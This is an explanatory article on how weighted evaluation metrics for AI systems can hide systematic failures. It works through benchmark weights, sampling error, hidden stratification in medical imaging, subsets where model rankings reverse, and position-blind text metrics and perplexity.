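# Blind spots of weighted evaluation metrics for AI outputs

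## What a weighted score is and where its weights come from

Developers and buyers usually compare AI systems by a single number, such as the percentage of exam questions that a language model (a program that produces text in reply to text) answers correctly, the share of programming tasks it completes, or an index that combines several such results. Nearly all of these numbers are weighted averages, in which some cases, some parts of an answer and some tests count for more than others. Good results in one place can therefore make up for bad results in another, and a system that fails repeatedly where the weight is small can keep a high score. A blind spot of the score is a group of cases where failures matter but have little effect on the score.

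To write such a score down, divide the cases into regions, groups that share a feature, such as all questions about drug doses. Let eᵣ be the error rate in region r, and let wᵣ be the region's score weight, which fixes how much it counts. The weighted score is

M = Σᵣ wᵣeᵣ, where no weight is negative and all weights add up to 1.

M is an error, so lower is better. A published accuracy is 1 − M with the same weights.

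An average with no stated weights still has implicit ones. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, has 14,042 test questions in 57 subjects, and the usual score is the fraction answered correctly. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) expresses such a score as a weighted mean in which each subdomain's weight is its share of the questions. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) lists 100 test questions in abstract algebra and 390 in high school macroeconomics, so the first subject has a weight of 0.7% and the second 2.8%. These weights reflect the number of questions in each file, regardless of how important anyone thinks the two subjects are.

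Averaging the 57 subject accuracies instead gives each subject a weight of 1.75%. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026) compares both averages for six models, and all six score higher with equal subject weights. Qwen3 8B, for instance, rises from 74.36% to 76.44% on the same answers. Neither average shows that its accuracy ranges from 45.0% to 93.8% across subjects.

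Equal weights are no more neutral than other weights, because they depend on where someone drew the lines between regions. Splitting biology into botany and zoology, for example, makes biology count twice. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which fits a statistical model to scores from many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), acknowledges that splitting a benchmark into two of similar difficulty in effect doubles its weight. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) rejects raw totals as a fair summary of MMLU because the subjects differ so much in length. It adds that suitable weights are not easy to find, because the subjects also differ so much in other statistical properties.

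### Four places where weights enter

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) divides evaluation into selecting test items, scoring the model's answer to each, and aggregating the scores. Scoring involves two further selections, because a model can give many different answers to one question, and the evaluator (the person, test suite, formula or other language model that judges the outputs) may look at only part of an answer. Weights therefore enter through the choice of test items, the choice of answers, the choice of which parts of an answer to judge, and the aggregation of scores.

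The choice of test inputs affects how much each topic counts in a score. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 18,707 consumer health queries from six public benchmarks by topic and purpose. Chronic disease management made up 5.5% of the queries, so it would have a weight of 0.055 in a plain average over them. Chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits to doctors' offices in the United States, though such visits are an imperfect guide to what people ask a chatbot. Rajkomar and colleagues argue that the benchmarks offer almost no evidence about whether models do worse on the neglected topics.

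Tests of general ability differ in the same way. According to *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), humanities and social science account for 25.5% of the questions in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of replies, and for more than half of those in MMLU. Both scores are treated as measures of "general capability", but they average over different mixtures of subjects.

Language models choose their words partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce different replies, and a score can depend on which one the evaluator draws. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) asked six freely available chatbots for antibiotic doses for three hypothetical patients with failing kidneys. Each investigator also gave one chatbot the same prompts three times. Relative to the lowest dose each chatbot gave, the recommended daily dose varied on average by 50% for OpenEvidence and 469%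 for ChatGPT, in the versions available in the summer of 2025. If a chatbot changed its dose when asked to explain itself, the summary tables showed only its first reply.

Running a prompt once gives all the weight to one of the model's possible replies. The sampling settings also affect the weights, especially the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks language models, generally sets the temperature to 0 for models that answer directly and 0.6 for those that first write out their reasoning. At temperature 0, a model gives its most probable reply nearly every time, so a dangerous reply that users with a higher setting get once in twenty attempts has a weight close to zero.

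**Which parts of an output the evaluator examines.** The formula also applies within a single output. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2024) shows a brain scan on which an algorithm marks diseased tissue. The algorithm finds 94% of the diseased voxels (the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels) but only 50% of the lesions, because a large lesion holds most of the voxels and the algorithm missed a small one. Weights can also leave out part of a text. On one test of office work, Artificial Analysis has a grading model that cannot open the cited sources, so it instructs the model to judge whether citations are present, specific and well formed, with no weight on whether they are true.

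The weights an evaluator uses to combine partial scores are usually explicit. Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis index gives 10% to a set of 40 hard science problems and 5% to a set of 657 tasks in business software. One answer can change the total by at most the weight of its set divided by the number of questions in that set, so a single science problem counts about 33 times as much as a single software task. These weights can also change. In September 2026, under version 4.3, the index's four categories counted 30, 20, 30 and 20%; in version 5.0.1, a somewhat different set of four categories counts 25% each.

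Rules for handling unusable answers also set weights. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, found a reported score of 100% that was based on only two of the model's 1,000 answers. The scoring program accepted those two as valid, and both were correct. It rejected the other 998, which gave them a weight of zero.

### Score weight and inspection share

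A region's inspection share is the fraction of all examined items that come from it. In a plain average, this share equals the region's weight in the score, but in an index the two can differ widely. The nine tests in the Artificial Analysis index contain 5,156 questions and tasks. A test of factual knowledge supplies 3,000 of them, or 58%, but has a score weight of 15%. The 40 science problems are 0.8% of the total but have a score weight of 10%.

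The number of examined cases determines how precisely the evaluator knows the error rate. For n independent cases and a true error rate e, the standard error (the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one) is √(e(1 − e)/n). If the system errs 40% of the time in a region, the standard error is about 3 percentage points with 300 cases and 28 points with three. With three cases, there is also a 22% chance that the evaluator sees no errors at all. A region with a weight of 0.3 may well rest on only three cases, which makes nearly a third of the score close to guesswork. Conversely, the evaluator may have thousands of cases, and so know the error rate very precisely, in a region with little weight.

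### Target weights and a running example

The target weight, vᵣ, is how much a region ought to count. It depends on the decision the score is meant to support, and neither of the quantities above determines it. A firm choosing a writing aid for its staff might base its target weights on usage. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) reports that practical guidance makes up 28.8% of conversations, information seeking 22.0%, writing 21.5% and technical help 8.5%. A hospital would care more about harm. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) presents a benchmark of 1,100 medical consultation tasks that measures both the severity and the frequency of potential errors. An evaluator who counted all errors equally would ignore the differences in severity. Following the systems' advice directly carried a potential for severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

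In an invented example, an assistant handles routine questions, long documents and questions about drug doses, and its operator weights the score by how often each kind of task comes up. System A is one candidate for the job.

| Region | Score weight w (share of use) | Error rate of System A | Contribution to M | Target weight v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine questions | 0.90 | 4% | 3.6 points | 0.5 |
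| Long documents | 0.09 | 10% | 0.9 points | 0.2 |
| Drug doses | 0.01 | 40% | 0.4 points | 0.3 |
| Total | 1.00 | | M = 4.9% | 1.0 |

The target weights are stipulated to reflect harm, and no test result could prove them right. If each target weight is proportional to the share of use times the harm of one error, then an error in a long document is four times as bad as an error on a routine question, and a wrong dose is 54 times as bad. Someone who finds 54 too high or too low can change it and recompute the weights. With the current weights, the same three error rates average 16%.

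An error rate of 40% on drug doses is plausible for difficult cases. In the kidney study by Hambrick and colleagues, the chatbots' doses agreed with the investigators' reading of the literature 63% of the time on average. The study used three deliberately demanding patients and chatbots that are now a year old, so the figure is weak evidence of how current systems handle ordinary dose questions.

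Suppose the operator checks 1,000 conversations drawn at random. About ten will concern drug doses, and the standard error for those ten is 15 points. Adding 490 dose questions would reduce it to about 2 points. Drug doses would then make up roughly a third of what the operator checks, up from 1%, but they would still contribute 0.4 points to M as long as their score weight stayed at 0.01.

### What counts as a blind spot

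A blind spot is a region whose target weight is not small but where systematic errors barely change the score. Errors are systematic when they recur across the region for a common cause. Drug doses are a blind spot of the operator's score if System A's mistakes there share a cause, such as confusing a single dose with a daily total. Removing all of these mistakes would lower M only from 4.9% to 4.5%.

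Research on image recognition uses the word a little differently. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) defines a blindspot as a set of images that share a human-understandable concept and on which the model does significantly worse than on the rest. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) gives the example of tennis rackets without people. *The Spotlight* (2021) describes systematic errors in nearly the same terms, as poor performance on coherent subsets of the data by models that do well on average. The formal definition involves only the model and its data. In a weighted evaluation, a blind spot depends on the model, the score and the decision together. If drug doses had a score weight of 0.3, System A would be as bad at them as before, but its failures would add 12 points to M and be hard to overlook.

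Random noise can look like a blind spot. A set containing all of a model's mistakes has an error rate of 100%, but the mistakes may have nothing else in common. Plumb and colleagues imagine a classifier that correctly labels 90% of images of zebras with people. A search tool that returned only the mislabeled 10% would suggest that the model fails on all such images. Small regions can also look like blind spots by chance. If 57 regions have ten questions each and a true error rate of 10%, there is about a 50% chance that at least one shows four or more errors. The remedy is to measure again on other cases. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* does this within MMLU by randomly splitting each subject's questions into two halves, 500 times, and checking whether the subjects that are hard for a model in one half are also hard in the other.

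A faulty answer key passes that check because its errors are as stable as the model's would be. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. In its virology sample, over 57% of questions contained errors, and 30% had a wrong reference answer. A model that knew virology perfectly would seem seriously weak in it, and more questions from the same source would only reinforce that impression. Finding the errors requires someone to recheck the reference answers. Answer keys for drug doses can have this problem too, since experts and handbooks disagree. In the kidney study, Claude's doses agreed with the investigators' consensus 69.3% of the time and with Lexicomp, a standard drug reference, 27.7% of the time.

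People also know about and accept some failures. Artificial Analysis states that its index is a primarily text-based, English-language suite, and it tests other languages separately. If a buyer's users all write in English, a model's poor Hindi has a target weight near zero, so leaving it out of the index does no harm. The omission becomes a blind spot when a buyer in Delhi uses the same index to choose an assistant for Hindi speakers.

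## Why systematic errors survive in groups of cases that count for little

The decision that a score supports has its own average over the same regions. This average is V, the target-weighted error:

V = Σᵣ vᵣeᵣ

V uses the same error rates as the weighted score M, with target weights in place of score weights. The difference between the two is

V − M = Σᵣ (vᵣ − wᵣ)eᵣ.

For System A, the assistant in the running example, the gap between V (16%) and M (4.9%) is 11.1 points. Routine questions contribute (0.5 − 0.9) × 4% = −1.6 points, long documents 1.1 points, and drug doses 11.6 points. Wrong doses make up three quarters of V but 8% of M.

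If the metric's weights match the weights that suit the decision, every bracket is zero and so is the gap. The gap is also zero if the system errs equally often in every region, because the common error rate then factors out of the sum and the brackets add up to zero (each set of weights adds up to 1). The metric therefore gives a misleading figure only when its weights are mismatched and the error rate varies between regions.

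Even then the terms may cancel. If System A got 1.7% of drug doses wrong instead of 40%, M and V would both be 4.5%, although its error rates would still range from 1.7% to 10%. If it got no doses wrong, V would be 4.0% and M 4.5%, so the score would make the system look slightly worse than it is. The gap is the covariance between a region's error rate and its ratio vᵣ/wᵣ, with each region weighted as it is in the score, so the score makes a system look better than it is when its errors are concentrated in regions where that ratio is high.

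### How much a good score rules out

An operator often knows M and both sets of weights but not the error rate in each region. M still limits V to some extent. Writing each term of V as (vᵣ/wᵣ) × wᵣeᵣ and replacing every ratio by the largest one gives

V ≤ max(vᵣ/wᵣ) × M.

In the example, the ratios are 0.56 for routine questions, 2.2 for long documents and 30 for drug doses. The bound is therefore 30 × 0.049 = 1.47, or 147%, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. To guarantee a V of at most 10% with this bound, the operator would need an M of at most 0.33%, about one-fifteenth of System A's.

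An older type of bound adds a distance instead of multiplying by a ratio. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) gives its general form, in which a model's accuracies on two data distributions differ by no more than a distance between the distributions, such as the total variation distance. For two sets of weights, the total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, here (0.40 + 0.11 + 0.29)/2 = 0.40, so V can be at most 44.9%.

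The exact worst case is a little lower. Errors on every dose question would use 1 point of M and add 30 points to V. The remaining 3.9 points of M would allow an error rate of 43% on long documents, which adds 8.7 points to V. In the best case, all the errors fall on routine questions, and V is 2.7%. A score of 4.9% can therefore correspond to a target-weighted error anywhere from 2.7% to 38.7%.

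If wᵣ is zero and vᵣ is not, no multiple of M bounds V. The system can fail on every case in region r while M stays at zero, and V can be as high as vᵣ. The office-work test from Artificial Analysis has such a region, because it gives no weight to whether citations are true.

These bounds assume that the examined cases in a region resemble the cases users bring. If the operator tests dose questions about healthy adults while many users ask about patients with failing kidneys, the measured error rate for drug doses is an average with the wrong weights, and the same gap appears within the region. Smaller regions help, but each contains fewer cases.

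### What a sample drawn by use can show

Each randomly drawn conversation has a 1% chance of being about a drug dose. In a sample of 100, the chance that none is about a drug dose is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, and the chance that the sample contains no wrong dose is 67%.

A sample of 500 conversations will contain about five dose questions, of which System A gets two wrong. The sample will contain about 25 errors in all, including 18 on routine questions and four or five on long documents. A developer who sorts these errors by type and starts with the most common will reach the dose errors last. With two wrong answers out of five, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate on dose questions runs from about 5% to 85%. The sample also has a 13% chance of containing no wrong doses.

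Repeating the evaluation after each software update does not help much either. If an update doubled the error rate on drug doses from 40% to 80%, M would rise by 0.4 points. With 500 conversations, the standard error of M is about 1 point, so the operator could not distinguish the change from ordinary variation. The operator would need nearly 12,000 conversations to reduce the standard error to half the size of the change.

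Suppose instead that the system answers all five dose questions correctly. The upper 95% limit on its error rate is the rate e at which all five answers would be correct only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − e)⁵ = 0.05 gives about 45%, so five correct answers are compatible with System A's actual error rate of 40%.

For larger samples there is a shortcut called the rule of three. If n cases show no errors, the upper 95% limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, recommends the rule for samples larger than 30. (For five cases it would give 60% instead of 45%.)

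*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, adds that the rule applies to subgroups such as age groups, with n as the number of cases in the subgroup. An operator who finds no wrong dose in 500 conversations can conclude that at most 0.6% of all conversations contain one. But if only 1% of conversations concern doses, up to 60% of those could still contain a wrong dose.

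To bring the upper limit on the error rate for drug doses down to 10%, the operator needs 29 dose questions answered without an error. Random sampling would take about 2,900 conversations to supply them, while a pharmacist could write 29 questions in an afternoon. But written questions are useful only to the extent that they resemble what users ask. Neither approach is practical without further methods for failures far rarer than one in the sample size.

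The rule also assumes that the evaluator notices every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends checking how thorough the search for harms was before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If a checker recognizes only half of the wrong doses, the true limit is roughly twice what the rule gives.

### Hidden stratification in medical imaging

Often a region where a model performs poorly has no name, so no one can look up how many cases it contains or its error rate. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) described this problem in programs that read X-rays and called it hidden stratification, in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A label such as "lung cancer" covers tumors that differ in appearance and danger, so a test set that records only the label cannot show that a model misses one kind.

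Their best-known case concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The team took an existing model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, labeled for pneumothorax and 13 other conditions. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and found that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labeled the test images by whether a drain was visible, and the team measured the model's performance on each group separately.

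The overall AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87. AUC is the chance that a model rates a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The model's positive predictions were correct 90% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second. Since 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had drains, the overall AUC would be about 0.91, not 0.87, if all three AUCs had used the same images without pneumothorax. Those images therefore probably differed.

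The difference between the groups is large enough to remain despite that problem, and the model does worse on the patients who most need a diagnosis. Patients with drains have already been treated, while an untreated pneumothorax can kill. A hospital that wants software to catch collapsed lungs before a doctor does would therefore put nearly all of its target weight on the 20% of cases without drains. The model had partly learned to recognize the treatment, and the overall figure mostly measured how well it recognized it.

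The other two datasets show that a subset's small share of cases is only one of several reasons a model may perform poorly on it. A hip-fracture model with an AUC of 0.994 detected 98.1% of 643 fractures, missing about twelve. It detected 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures (breaks through the neck of the thighbone), so 13% of the fractures accounted for more than half of the misses. It detected 90.0% of 38 subtle fractures, missing about four, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report the difference from the overall rate as statistically significant.

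In a set of limb X-rays labeled normal or abnormal, the model was weak on the largest subset. Degenerative joint disease appeared in 43% of the abnormal images, and the model's AUC for them was 0.76, compared with 0.91 overall. Images with metal hardware made up only 11%, but their AUC was 0.98 because screws and plates are easy to see. The original labels marked just 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal, so some of the apparent failures may have been labeling errors. The team also thought this weakness was unlikely to matter clinically, since degenerative disease is rarely an urgent or unexpected finding. These cases should therefore get little weight in the evaluation, and the model's weakness on them is not a blind spot.

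Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. They associated poor performance with four features: few cases, unreliable labels, subtle visual signs, and a misleading cue such as the chest drain. When a subset has few cases, the model has little to learn from, and its errors there barely change the overall score. The other three features raise the error rate in subsets of any size, but the average can still be high if the model does well on the remaining cases.

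The study shows that such failures occur, but not how often, because the team chose datasets where it expected to find them. Its models were narrow image classifiers from the late 2010s, but the problem has persisted in medical imaging. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examined models that classify suspicious areas on mammograms and found that they missed more abnormalities where the breast tissue showed architectural distortion. The difference remained after accounting for breast density, race and age. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* calls for separate results on relevant subsets and notes that this is an important requirement for approval by the FDA, the American drug and device regulator.

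Reporting results separately for each group can also mislead. A model may do worse on older patients only because they more often have a condition it handles badly, in which case collecting more images of older patients without that condition would not help. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) recommends stating causal assumptions and reweighting results to control for such differences between groups. Reddy's essay on AI in radiology, *When Accuracy is Not Enough*, warns that a breakdown with too few cases per group is only noise that looks rigorous.

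### Whether a good average predicts good results elsewhere

Blind spots would matter less if the systems with the best averages were also the best in every region, because a buyer could then pick the system with the best M and expect it to be the best for drug doses too. There is substantial evidence that something like this is true.

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, mostly for recognizing images. They tested each model on fresh data from its training source (in-distribution data) and on data from a different source or under different conditions (out-of-distribution data). Because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, they stretched both axes with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, before plotting one accuracy against the other.

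The points fell close to a straight line, a pattern now called accuracy on the line. For 219 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the line explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected version of the test. It explained 98.4% for satellite images from later years. For wildlife photographs from new camera locations, it explained 88.1% among models first trained on ImageNet and 53.6% among models that were not.

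The pattern had clear exceptions. Models that were 95% accurate on tissue slides from the familiar hospitals were anywhere from about 50% (the same as guessing) to 95% accurate on slides from a new hospital. The pattern also broke for small photographs with added random noise, where the line explained only 44% of the variation.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why a line appears. Two classes of data form round clouds in a space with d dimensions. When conditions change, the distance between the centers grows or shrinks by a factor α, the spread changes by a factor γ, and the centers also move in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to whatever a classifier uses to separate the classes, so the movement hardly affects it. For a linear classifier, this gives

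Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy),

with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. The line can fail if the noise changes the shape of the clouds. As a check, the team added noise with the same covariance as the photographs, and the share of explained variation rose from 44% to 93%. The line can also fail if someone who knows the classifiers chooses the direction of the change. Systematic errors resemble this second case more than a random shift, because they occur where a cue that the model relies on stops working.

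Even if accuracies fell exactly on a line of this form, so that systems ranked the same in both regions, the best system could still make enough errors to be dangerous. Suppose System A's accuracies on routine questions (96%) and drug doses (60%) lay on such a line. Halving its error rate on routine questions from 4% to 2% would lower its error rate on doses only from 40% to about 38%.

### Subsets where the ranking reverses

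The ranking of models may also depend on averaging. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for parts of the new data where models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per task and recorded which new examples each model got right. Their method, OODSelect, fixes the number of examples to choose and searches for the set that minimizes the correlation between accuracy on the familiar data and accuracy on the chosen examples. There are too many combinations to try them all, so each example starts with an adjustable weight between 0 and 1. The program changes these weights step by step to lower the correlation, with a penalty for straying from the chosen number of examples.

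A search like this could exploit chance patterns, so the team used 60% of the models to choose the examples, 20% to tune the method and the last 20% to measure the result. For each task, the table lists the largest subset on which the correlation was still −0.3 or lower.

| Task | Subset, as share of the new data | Correlation on all new data | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
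|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Toxic online comments | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Objects in photographs | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife photographs | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Objects in sketches | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

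In random subsets of similar size, correlations stayed close to those in the full data. The last column matters most to a buyer, because choosing a system depends on how the candidates rank. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that outliers do not drive their results, but the rank correlation is positive in two of the seven rows, so at those sizes the order of the models does not reverse.

The whole set of X-rays can show a strongly positive correlation while 77% of them show a negative one, because correlation measures direction and consistency, not size. If a better model loses 2 points on the 77% and gains 20 points on the other 23%, its average rises by about 3 points. A region can therefore get worse unnoticed even if it has most of the weight, provided the gains elsewhere are large enough.

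The result is easy to overstate. In the MIT EECS news article *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, coauthor Marzyeh Ghassemi says that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data." Those percentages match the subset sizes at which the correlation is still −0.3 or lower, but a correlation of that strength does not mean that the best average model ranks last on them. In the published abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues write that the positive correlation "can be" an artifact of averaging, a weaker claim than the preprint's "is often".

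It is also unclear whether the cases in these subsets share a feature. The method tends to pick the same examples at different subset sizes, which suggests some common structure. In the chest X-rays, a category of pleural conditions (affecting the lining of the lungs) was more common in the subset (68%) than in the full data (61%). This difference is modest, and a hospital could not have used it to identify in advance which patients to worry about. AI models asked to describe the subsets in words gave inconsistent results.

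Wrong labels could produce some of the same pattern, since a model that reads X-rays better will disagree more often with a mistaken label. Salaudeen and colleagues compared their subsets with the examples that models most often got wrong. In small subsets of those examples, correlations were mostly near zero. The chosen examples are therefore not simply the hardest ones, but they could still include labeling errors on which good and bad models disagree. Such errors could hardly account for 77% of a dataset, though they might matter for the smaller subsets.

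The reversals may also be specific to models trained on one narrow source. Vision-language models, which learn from large collections of images and text, showed positive correlations on the same subsets, and the lowest correlation for each task was between 0.62 and 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues caution against reading this as robustness, because these models may have seen the test data in training, or may have trained on neither source.

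Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause a real reversal, in which accuracy under old conditions correlates negatively with accuracy under new ones. For linear classifiers, they prove a lower bound on the error under new conditions. Misleading shortcuts can have a similar effect, because they crowd out the more complex features that would continue to work.

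The two bodies of work are compatible, since Miller and colleagues measured averages over whole test sets and Salaudeen and colleagues measured selected parts of them. A buyer can't use either to predict performance in a particular region. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (2026) compares the order of candidate models on scientific prediction tasks before and after a change of data. On molecular tasks the order carried over fairly well, with rank correlations from 0.44 to 0.77. On two protein tasks it hardly carried over (0.01 and −0.10). On one of the protein tasks, selecting a model by its results on held-out data gave a mean squared error of 22.92, compared with 20.58 for the best candidate in the pool.

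## Parts of an output that the evaluator does not examine

The error rates in a weighted score come from an evaluator who judges outputs one at a time, and each judgment also gives weights to the parts of the output. A reader who skims a long reply gives most of the weight to its opening, and a program that checks only the final number gives none to the reasoning. Errors in a part with no weight are missing from the region's measured error rate, and changing the region weights cannot recover them. If the evaluator in the running example never notices a wrong dose, System A appears to get every dose right, and even V, the target-weighted error, is measured as 4% instead of 16%.

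Evaluators rarely state the weights they apply within an output. Anyone who can run the evaluator can estimate them, however, by damaging an output on purpose. Suppose the score of an output is

S = Σₚ aₚqₚ,

where qₚ is the quality of part p and aₚ is the weight of that part. An error that lowers the quality of part p by d lowers S by aₚd. If the same error does equal damage d in two places, the ratio of the two drops in S is the ratio of the weights. Planting different kinds of error in one place shows which kinds count. Few real evaluators compute a sum like this, so the drops are a rough guide to how sensitive the score is to each place.

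### The same error in different places

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, tested metrics that use a language model to score text. They took human-written text, which such metrics should rate highly, and damaged it in a controlled way. A metric failed a test if the damaged text scored no worse than the original.

One of the metrics was MAUVE, which compares a set of machine-written texts with a set of human-written ones. A language model converts each text into a list of numbers, called its features, and the score is close to 1 if the two sets have similar features. The team took 2,000 paragraphs of about 256 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one) and used half as the human reference. In each of the other 1,000, they replaced ten consecutive tokens, about 4% of the text, with either random tokens or the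 same ten in shuffled order.

| Damage | Place | Fall in MAUVE, GPT-2 features | Fall in MAUVE, RoBERTa features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | Start | 1.3% | 96.1% |
| Random tokens | Middle | 6.5% | 89.7% |
| Random tokens | End | 99.4% | 96.3% |
| Shuffled tokens | Start | 4.7% | 64.7% |
| Shuffled tokens | Middle | 1.8% | 37.8% |
| Shuffled tokens | End | 97.9% | 75.0% |

When MAUVE used features from GPT-2, an early language model and its default at the time, random tokens at the end of a paragraph lowered the score about 76 times as much as the same damage at the start. A system that opened every text with gibberish would have scored 0.949, compared with 0.961 for undamaged human writing. The metric technically passes the test under the team's rule because 0.949 is lower than 0.961, but the drop is small. The size of a drop therefore matters as well as its direction.

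With features from RoBERTa, another early language model, the random tokens lowered the score by about 90% or more wherever they were placed. These drops are too close to the maximum to show whether one position counts more than another. Shuffling tokens is a milder error, and its results suggest that the middle has somewhat less weight than the two ends.

MAUVE takes its features from the model's representation of the final token. That representation includes information about earlier tokens only through attention, the mechanism that lets the model draw on other parts of the text. He and colleagues plotted attention in GPT-2 and RoBERTa. GPT-2 attended mostly to nearby tokens, so the end of the text dominated its features, while RoBERTa attended to particular tokens regardless of their distance. The attention plots fit the scores well, but the team did not alter the attention to confirm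 that it was the cause.

A metric can be sensitive to every position in a text and still miss some kinds of error. When the team swapped sentences within paragraphs, which destroyed the order of events or the logic, MAUVE did not properly register the change with either of the earlier sets of features. It passed with features from ELECTRA, a model trained to spot replaced tokens.

Truncating summaries exposed a different weakness in BERTScore, a metric that compares a text with a reference. Its precision measures how much of the summary matches the reference, and its recall measures how much of the reference the summary covers. As researchers cut more text from the end, recall fell but precision rose, and the usual average of the two did not fall. The researchers suspect that the openings of different summaries overlap more than the later parts do, and they recommend reporting both numbers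 or giving recall more weight. All the metrics passed the truncation test on one set of translations, where the two human versions differed by only a few tokens. A metric's apparent weights therefore depend partly on the test material.

These metrics use models that are several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the test works on any evaluator that returns a score.

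### Averages over every token

Perplexity, a standard measure of language models, states its weights openly. For a text of n tokens x₁, …, xₙ, it is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)),

where P is the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. Lower is better, and every token has a weight of 1/n. Suppose that ten tokens in a text of 1,000 depend on something said much earlier, and that a model gives each of them a probability of 0.1 where a better model gives 0.9. Its perplexity is only 2.2% higher if the two models agree on the other 990 tokens.

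Developers used low perplexity on long texts as evidence that their models could use the information in those texts. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) tested LLaMA 2, which can process only 4,096 tokens at a time, by having it predict each token of a much longer text from roughly the previous 4,000. It achieved low perplexity even though it could never process the whole text at once.

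Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, traced perplexity's weakness on long contexts to averaging over all tokens. In one test, a model has to retrieve a number from a particular line of a long document. Most of the reply repeats the wording of the question, which a model can predict without looking at the document. Perplexity on the number's tokens correlated strongly with accuracy, while perplexity on the rest of the reply hardly correlated with it.

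Ordinary text has no marked answers, so the team needed another way to find the tokens that matter. They had a strong model predict each token twice, once from all the preceding text and once from only a short stretch of it, such as the last 64 tokens. The difference between the two log probabilities is the gain from long context. A gain of 2 means the full text makes the token about 7.4 times as likely. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens had a gain above 2.

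The team's alternative, LongPPL, averages only over tokens with a large gain that the strong model also predicts reasonably well. On the government reports, it had a correlation of −0.96 with scores on a benchmark of long-text tasks (negative because lower perplexity is better), while ordinary perplexity showed almost none. But LongPPL gives zero weight to any token that the strong model cannot connect with an earlier passage, so it does not penalize an evaluated model for missing that connection.

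Reweighting also helps only with the problem it was designed to solve. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) applied two versions of LongPPL, which corrects perplexity for long context, to short reasoning texts. Both predicted less well than ordinary perplexity, with rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62 compared with 0.82, because texts that short left little to correct.

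Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem about this dilution in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, using the task of copying a string of zeros and ones. Suppose a model of the usual design can copy every initial stretch of some endless string, choosing each correct digit with near certainty. Then, beyond some length, there must be other strings that the model copies incorrectly even though its average log-perplexity on them is close to zero.

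A model may be asked to copy a string of 1,000 zeros and another of 999 zeros followed by a one. As strings grow longer, changing a single digit has less effect on what the model computes, so it eventually writes a zero as the last digit of both. If it gives the correct last digit of the second string a probability of 0.001, that error adds 6.9 to the total log loss but only 0.0069 to the average per digit. This pattern appeared in a small model trained on the task and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B. The theorem assumes that the model always chooses its most probable next digit, though a related result covers random sampling.

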